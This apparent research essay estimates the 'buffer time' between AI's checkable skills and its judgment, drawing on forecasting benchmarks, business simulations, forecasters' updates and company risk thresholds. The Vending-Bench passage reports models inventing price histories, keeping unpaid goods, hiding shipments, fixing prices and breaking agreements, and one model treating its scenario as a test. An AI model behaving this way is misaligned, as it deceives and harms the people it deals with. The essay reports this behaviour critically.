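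ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always answering 50%. In October 2026, according to Harford, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. These scores put superforecasters much closer to guessing than to perfection, so the best AI system has matched them but still has plenty of room to improve.

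### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had expected AI systems to take slightly longer to match superforecasters. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI systems were about a year of progress behind and extrapolated that they would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

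ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. AI matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so the Institute considers them a better test of judgment. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to overtake the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

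The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares the result to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a superforecaster's objection that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

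Market questions are also a weaker test than they seem. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions, yet counts as much toward their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. It also explains that ForecastBench uses the market price's error to set each market question's difficulty, so the score measures how a forecaster did relative to the market. The superforecasters' error was about 0.017 Brier points lower than the market's. A system that starts from the market price also relies on other people's judgment.

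Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots at the same time, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The table gives the results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Under Metaculus's own scoring rule, zero means the two teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better.

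| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then nearly closed the gap with the professionals. The change is too large to be luck in the choice of questions alone, because Metaculus's 95% intervals for the gap don't overlap: −28.6 to −11.4 for the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 for spring 2026. But the bots haven't clearly matched individual professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer four did.

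Part of the gain comes from scaffolds. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a model a news summary and a short prompt. One came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. The spring 2026 winner ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

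### How much judgment does forecasting need?

Forecasting may depend less on judgment than people thought. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's. But he now believes people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour and look up how often similar events happened in the past. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

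If he is right, AI caught up in forecasting partly by needing less judgment, much as Greenblatt's agents made up for poor taste with extra work. This progress would still matter for buffer time, because a system that forecasts better than a government's analysts is useful whatever its method. But the advantage would shrink where there are few similar past cases, as with a new kind of war or a new technology.

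Forecasters have a poor record on at least one such subject, AI itself. Alexander notes that this summer top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. One surprise proves little, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

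Strategy also requires conditional and causal forecasts. A manager needs to know what will happen if the company cuts its prices, and whether the cut would be the cause. Companies often cut prices because demand is falling, so a forecaster could correctly predict weak sales after a cut even if the cut helped. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed think AI is improving at conditional questions but still trails top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

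Even excellent conditional forecasts in tournaments don't show that AI can come up with good options, because the questions are supplied by someone else. For example, someone has to think of cutting prices before anyone can forecast the effect.

### A year in charge of a vending machine

Business simulations test strategic judgment, at least on a small scale. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and managing stock. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which describes the first version, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the models running out of memory.

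The second version starts each model with $500 and scores it by its bank balance after a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
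| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times the best score here. So models can keep a business going for a year but miss most of the available profit.

Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's Sol model earned 50% more than its predecessor, but Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the averages cover only five or six runs and vary by $1,000 to $2,000. Claude Fable 5.2, which had by far the best score on the freelance projects, came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as parts of a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some of its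 suspicion was justified, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers. Its low rank may therefore reflect how it behaves in tests as much as its business sense.

High scores can also be misleading, because they may come from tactics that would backfire in a real market. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that in a July competition between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. The winner, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 agreements. A real supplier could sue or refuse further orders, and price-fixing is illegal in many countries, so a simulation that leaves out these consequences rewards bad strategy.

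### Real money and real customers

In a test published on 5 December 2026, Andon Labs had AI models run real businesses instead of simulated ones. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but could not contact strangers to sell to them. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

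In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one business that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and another with a Santa theme made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra, which sold nothing and spent little on advertising, came first with an average loss of $89.

This apparent failure is weak evidence about AI's judgment. Most people would also be losing money three days after launching a business, and the test had no human entrants for comparison. The ranking is even less informative, because a model that spent nothing would have beaten all the others. Over such a short period, caution scored better than any investment that takes time to pay off. A six-month test that included people starting businesses under the same rules would be much more useful.

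Longer real-world trials haven't gone well either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report of an AI-run shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. An earlier AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after journalists talked it into giving away all its stock. Simulated customers had not tried as hard to exploit it, and a system this easy to manipulate would do badly against any serious opponent.

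### What expert ratings could add

Experts can rate a plan without waiting years for its results, and they can consider things a bank balance doesn't measure, such as honesty and legal risk. But Tetlock's early work found that specialists barely beat chance at predicting events in their own field, so their approval is limited evidence that a plan will work. Experts also preferred AI research ideas on paper, but those ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out. A panel could similarly overrate a policy memo because it is fluent.

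A convincing study would use decisions that organisations currently face, with details that no model could have seen in training. A model and two experienced strategists would each write a memo using the same documents and the same budget, and an editor would cut the memos to the same length. A panel of experts would then compare the memos without knowing who wrote them. Including a second strategist would show how often the panel prefers one competent person's advice to another's.

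Two additions would deal with the weaknesses of expert opinion. Each memo would give probabilities for the consequences of every option, so researchers could later score the forecasts for the option the organisation chose. A separate team would play the organisation's rivals and try to defeat each plan. If the panel liked the AI's memos but the rival team easily defeated its plans, the model would have learned to write like a strategist but not to plan well.

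### Ten predictions in five fields

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored her predictions on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
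|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper that a top journal would publish: ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel: clearly not |
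| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-like film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, games somewhat ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The raw count is less striking, since her probabilities implied that about five of the ten predictions would come true by the end of December, and three or four had by mid-August, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts.

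The paper was ambiguous because AI agents had already found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Even in mathematics, the field that had moved fastest, agents were worse at judging what readers would find clear than at finding results.

AI seems able to do every step of planning a child's party, from writing invitations to ordering food, yet Cotra knew of no case in which an agent had done the whole job. Agents may be able to do it, but only with more setup and expense than a child's party is worth. That wouldn't explain the lack of AI-planned weddings, since people would pay well for a service that could plan one. Cotra expects poor reliability and judgment to be a serious problem in a real project of that size, which involves months of negotiating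 with vendors and guests within a budget.

These results compare AI with Cotra's own expectations, so progress rated "on track" may still be fast, and a field can be "ahead" because she underestimated it at the start. AI models also helped with the scoring. For example, Claude Fable's assessment leaned towards counting the party as achieved, but Cotra sided with GPT-5.6 Sol's more sceptical one. Her main caveat is that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Even the wedding has a date, a budget and a guest list, while a business strategy or a research programme may start without an agreed goal.

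## How should each sign change an estimate of buffer time?

We have to say which danger an estimate of buffer time is for before we can base it on evidence like Cotra's. Different dangers depend on different AI skills, so a result that shortens one estimate by years may leave another unchanged.

### Buffer time for one danger

For a danger *d*, let *t*ₑ(*d*) be the date by which AI has all the easy-to-verify skills the danger requires, and *t*ₕ(*d*) the date when it gains the last of the hard-to-verify ones. Buffer time is then

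*B*(*d*) = *t*ₕ(*d*) − *t*ₑ(*d*),

or zero if the danger needs no hard-to-verify skill or if those skills arrive first.

Buffer time is closest to zero for cyberattacks, because attacks are easy to check and agents are already good at them, as Greenblatt of Redwood Research found. A long hacking campaign also takes judgment, such as choosing a victim and deciding when to lie low, but a human attacker can supply that.

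People can shorten the buffer for other dangers in the same way. If researchers choose the directions and leave the rest to agents, AI development could speed up a lot before any agent has good research taste. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's assessment of its own risks for missing this possibility. The buffer should last longest for dangers in which AI acts without human help, because the AI has to supply all the judgment.

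Buffer time is also different from the time left to prepare. Suppose AI will have the judgment needed for some danger in 2029. If the checkable skills arrive in 2026 instead of 2027, the buffer grows from two years to three, but nobody gets more time to prepare. A sign matters for preparation only if it changes *t*ₕ.

Subtracting one median forecast from another gives the wrong buffer. Greenblatt forecasts two milestones. At the first, a leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. At the second, AI beats top human experts at nearly everything. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but his median estimate of the time between them is only about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035. The numbers differ for two reasons. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up to make the second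 median date later. The wait for the second milestone is also more likely to be short if the first arrives early. Averages avoid the first of these two problems, so the example below uses them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, for some danger, either the gap is closing and the buffer is 1 year, or the gap is holding and the buffer is 4 years. Someone who assigns these probabilities of 40% and 60% expects a buffer of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 years.

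Then a sign appears. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the gap is closing:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the gap is closing) / (chance of the sign if it is holding).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the sign is three times as likely when the gap is closing as when it isn't, the odds that the gap is closing rise from 0.67 (0.4/0.6) to 2. The probability rises from 40% to 67%, and the expected buffer falls to 2.0 years.

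A second sign usually adds less evidence than the first because the two are related. For example, an AI judge may have graded both results. Once the first sign has appeared, the second might follow 78% of the time if the gap is closing and 60% of the time if it is holding. Seeing the second sign would then multiply the odds that the gap is closing rather than holding by only 1.3.

| Evidence | Chance that the gap is closing | Expected buffer |
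|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 2.8 years |
| First sign (ratio 3) | 67% | 2.0 years |
| Both signs (second ratio 1.3) | 72% | 1.8 years |
| Both signs, wrongly treated as independent (second ratio 3) | 86% | 1.4 years |

A sign that fails to appear is also evidence. Suppose the first sign had a 60% chance of appearing within the year if the gap was closing and a 20% chance if it was holding. If the year passes without it, the chance that the gap is closing drops to 25% and the expected buffer rises to 3.25 years. A forecaster who shortens the estimate when signs appear but never lengthens it when they don't will underestimate the buffer.

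The average can mislead planners, though. After the first sign, the expected buffer is 2.0 years, but neither possible buffer is two years long. There is a 67% chance that the buffer is only one year, so a safeguard that takes two years to build would probably come too late.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The mistake in the last row of the table is double counting, which AI judges often cause in this field. Language models have graded rubric-trained answers, office work on GDPval-AA and AI-written papers. If those models favor long, fluent text, the scores will rise together without any improvement in judgment. A new model can also lead to double counting, because gains on ten benchmarks from one release are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

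The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, faced this problem in August 2026. It used three methods to predict when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The methods separately extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and METR's time horizons. They gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, described the answers as independent and became somewhat more confident.

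He should have become only slightly more confident, because he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself, the methods shared a model, and better coding agents would raise all three inputs. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices, though its members mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used six methods to forecast when AI will reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. The forecasts run from February 2027 to mid-2028. They rest on fewer than six separate pieces of evidence, because two of the methods are a full model and its simplified version, and two others can draw on the same self-reports of how much AI speeds up work.

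More evidence can reverse part of an update. When Lifland and colleagues entered a 1.7-times AI speedup of progress for November into their full model, it predicted a superhuman researcher in February 2027. When they added an estimate of 1.2 times for May, the forecast moved later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than the rate assumed in the model.

If learning that the first result was a mistake would also make the second look doubtful, the two should count for little more than one.

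### How much each sign is worth

The ratings in the table are judgments, not measurements, of how much each sign would change the estimate if it appeared. A weak sign has a likelihood ratio of up to about 1.5, which would leave the invented buffer at 2.5 years or more. A moderate sign has a ratio between 1.5 and 3, and a strong sign has a ratio above 3, which would cut the buffer to less than 2.0 years.

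| Sign | What it measures | How early it comes | How easily it misleads | Effect on the buffer | Dangers it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric training raises scores from a separate AI grader | Whether developers can train open-ended skills | Early | Easily, through padding and shared blind spots | Shortens, weak | All that need judgment |
| Experts prefer a model's work in unfamiliar fields after training on checkable tasks alone | Spillover into judgment | Early | Not easily, if the comparison is blind | Shortens, strong | All that need judgment |
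| Maintainers accept AI code as often as human code | Taste in software | Middle | Not easily, but samples are small | Shortens, moderate | Automated AI research |
| People accept far more AI freelance work | Quality that a person can judge in minutes | Middle | Fairly easily, through bigger budgets and better scaffolds | Shortens, weak to moderate | Most, but indirectly |
| AI beats experts at choosing experiments with quick scores | Research taste with fast feedback | Middle | Fairly easily, because AI can correct bad guesses | Shortens, moderate | Automated AI research |
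| AI agrees no better with researchers about proposals after a year | Research taste without feedback | Middle | Fairly easily, because researchers disagree | Lengthens, weak to moderate | Automated AI research |
| AI research ideas match experts' ideas once people carry them out | Research taste, judged by results | Late | Not easily | Shortens, strong | Automated AI research |
| AI matches top forecasters on new questions | Prediction, not the invention of options | Middle | Fairly easily, if AI copies market prices | Shortens, weak to moderate | Out-planning governments or companies |
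| AI-run businesses do as well as human-run ones for months | Strategy with real opponents | Late | Not easily, if there are enough businesses | Shortens, strong | AI acting on its own |
| A company's staff report that AI makes them much faster | Mostly engineering | Middle | Very easily | Shortens, weak | Automated AI research |
| AI proves another famous theorem | Checkable skill | Any time | Easily, because it looks like general progress | Barely changes | Few directly |

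The theorem is in the last row because people who follow AI already expect it to be superb at mathematics. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, made this argument in July about an OpenAI model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by working methodically through possible approaches until one succeeded. He would have changed his mind if the model had shown sudden flashes of insight, which nobody trains models to have and which might carry over to other research. Similarly, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would by itself change an estimate of the buffer only a little, but it might change the estimate a lot if the model had found a new way of choosing what to try.

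Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats messy work as the sign most likely to lengthen his forecast. One of his examples is a Stockholm café that Andon Labs put under AI management. Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI manager also invented a floor plan for a seating permit and bought 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. If the AI-run shops became profitable and competed with human managers, he would become much more confident that AI can do whole jobs. Most new cafés lose money too, so the losses should lengthen the estimate by much less than steady profits would shorten it.

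A flat result should lengthen the buffer estimate more if the test was likely to detect progress. Scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark of research proposals, for example, have a margin of error of about 10 points. Suppose true agreement with the researchers would rise by 10 points in a year if the gap was closing and wouldn't rise at all if the gap was holding. With a fresh set of proposals each year, the chance of measuring a rise of less than 5 points would be about 24% if the gap was closing and 76% if it was holding. In the invented example, such a flat year would lengthen the expected buffer from 2.8 years to about 3.5. The real effect should be smaller, because disagreeing with the researchers isn't always a mistake.

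Choosing which cases to test can make a weak sign look strong. According to Wiblin, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff did 64% of the time, but the company had picked cases in which staff thought they had gone wrong. Where staff thought they had chosen well, Mythos had a better idea only 20% of the time. AI judges decided which direction was better. The 20% figure is more informative, because an AI research director would have to improve on good decisions as well as bad ones.

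Staff reports rank low because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR (2026) timed experienced developers and found that tasks took them 19% longer with AI in early 2025. In a later experiment, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because developers who expected a lot from AI may have been less willing to do tasks without it. It also warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

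### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

Most published forecasts give dates for automating AI research, not buffer times. They still show how much weight experienced forecasters put on different signs.

| Forecaster | Month | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April | Fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | about 15% | just under 30% |
| Kokotajlo | April | Fully automated coding, median date | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
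| Lifland | April | Fully automated coding, median date | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Wiblin | July | AI that can do essentially any job | not given | about a year sooner |
| Kokotajlo | November | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | likely in 2027 |

Greenblatt's update is fairly modest when expressed as odds. A footnote in his post gives 26% for full automation and 30% for the slightly weaker milestone described earlier, so the odds rose 2.0 to 2.4 times. The whole winter's evidence therefore counted for less than the single hypothetical sign above. The update also reversed an earlier cut. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records that he had lowered his estimate from about 25% to 15% after a disappointing year.

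In 2026 he moved his forecast for full automation closer, in large part because of agents' success on huge, easy-to-verify projects and an expected jump in the computing power companies use for training. He still thought taste was improving slowly, so the earlier date is consistent with a growing gap between checkable skill and judgment.

Cotra was more reluctant to extrapolate. In Planned Obsolescence, she didn't think the early arrival of her milestones should mechanically raise her probability of an extreme outcome such as AI taking over AI research. She cautioned that the tasks suited AI, and people she respected had told her in January that her predictions were somewhat too bullish. A solved olympiad problem may be strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics but almost no evidence of its ability to run a research programme.

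The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts more often and more mechanically. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April changes mainly to coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new data. He also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

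Early results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on verifiable tasks. In response, Eli Lifland raised his model parameter for how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in August. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because he had already expected faster progress than that. The same result can reasonably change one forecaster's estimate and not another's, so we can learn little from a published update without knowing what its author believed before.

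The group also tests its forecasting by comparing a scenario it wrote in advance with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) checks each measurable prediction in the scenario and finds that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to 75%. Writing the predictions in advance makes misses harder to explain away, but the estimate depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

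November's revision was much larger, mostly because of one report. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, that level had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

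Forecasters may have moved their estimates too far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't check it.

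Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report a speed-up that large 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Such a report should raise the forecaster's probability to only about 23%. To go much higher, the forecaster must either trust METR more or decide that the original 4% was a mistake. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had gone wrong, though they couldn't establish why. That is a reasonable response to a surprise, but their new dates depend on that conclusion.

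Forecasters' starting estimates still matter more than any of these updates. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was a 60% or higher chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. A month earlier, Greenblatt had put the chance of full automation at 26%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than four, which is about twice the factor by which Greenblatt's own odds had changed.

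### Could checkable skill alone erase the buffer?

If AI gets good enough at easy-to-verify work, it might speed up AI research so much that AI develops good judgment soon afterwards. A buffer that would last *B* years at the normal pace lasts *B*/*s* years if progress on judgment is *s* times as fast. At 1.7 times the normal pace, a 4-year buffer would shrink to 2.4 years. Reducing it to six months would take an eightfold speed-up.

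Greenblatt doubts that speeding up easily checked work alone could make today's research that much faster. Such work includes writing an efficient version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts or scaffolds against a cheap benchmark. Most other research either needs expensive experiments or takes taste to design and interpret. He therefore expects that the speed-up would be moderate before something else limited progress.

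A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. If a share *f* of research time goes on checkable work and AI makes that work instant, research speeds up by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *f*).

A share of one half gives a twofold speed-up, and a share of seven-eighths gives an eightfold one. The formula assumes that companies keep doing the same kind of research, whereas in the optimistic case the research itself changes. Greenblatt imagines AI that could do all easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, with no improvement at other tasks. He thinks AI research would then accelerate massively, probably by a very different route, such as making discoveries from huge numbers of tiny experiments.

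The main reply is that many important experiments, such as full-scale training runs, take so much computing power that researchers can run only a few and must choose which. Greenblatt argues that getting more out of scarce computing power than the top human experts do amounts to having research taste at least as good as theirs. In April, he thought AI was at least several years away from this at the current pace.

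Wiblin adds that computing power may limit progress even if AI replaces the whole staff. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical increase in the speed of its research. Better tools may also help less than they seem to. One researcher told him that a year of doctoral work from a decade ago now takes an afternoon, but the field has kept roughly the same pace because the problems have become harder. Wiblin thinks full automation might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20.

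The reply shows that taste is valuable, but it doesn't show that AI must match the best experts before research speeds up, because people can still supply the ideas. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So AI's skill at checkable tasks will probably make the buffer for automated AI research much shorter. Eliminating the buffer would require either a much larger speed-up than METR measured or a way to replace expensive experiments with cheap ones.

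### Thresholds fixed in advance

People can explain away almost any single result after it arrives. Companies and governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which results would make them act. Some AI companies already have such thresholds.

Anthropic's experience shows how a threshold can fail. One of its warning thresholds was AI doubling the speed of its research. In August it publicly reported that the speed-up was significant but had not reached two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found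 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty is this large. A better rule would set a probability threshold. For example, it could require the company to act once an outside assessor sees at least a 25% chance that the speed-up has passed 2. The assessor should also be able to publish the evidence, or at least show it to a second assessor.

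Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI in machine-learning research, one for accelerating it and one for automating it. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch (2026) gives about a 31% chance that the company will report crossing at least one before the end of 2027. Whether it reports a crossing depends partly on how strictly it interprets its own definitions.

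Four results would make good thresholds for the loss of buffer time. The exact numbers are suggestions.

- In at least 60% of 300 blind comparisons, experts in policy or biology prefer a model's work after large-scale training on checkable tasks alone. Governments should then plan for a shorter buffer for every danger that needs judgment.
- AI research ideas do as well as experts' ideas when people carry out both with equal budgets. A company should by then have safeguards that work even if agents choose the research directions.
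- An outside assessor sees at least a 25% chance that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research. The company should tighten its security and let outsiders check how it monitors its agents.
- Over six months, a group of AI-run businesses earns as much as a group that people started under the same rules. Nobody should then rely on poor strategy to limit AI that acts on its own.

Scores from AI judges, staff surveys and proofs of famous theorems would make poor thresholds because they can change a lot while AI's judgment stays the same. Benchmarks can also stop working before AI reaches the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An agreement should therefore state what happens if the test no longer gives a clear answer, or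 a company could treat a missing measurement as permission to continue.

The right threshold also depends on how long the response takes. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, the second and fourth results would probably come too late to start work on it. Work would have to start in response to an earlier sign, such as the blind comparisons, and the safeguard's funders would have to accept a greater risk of a false alarm.
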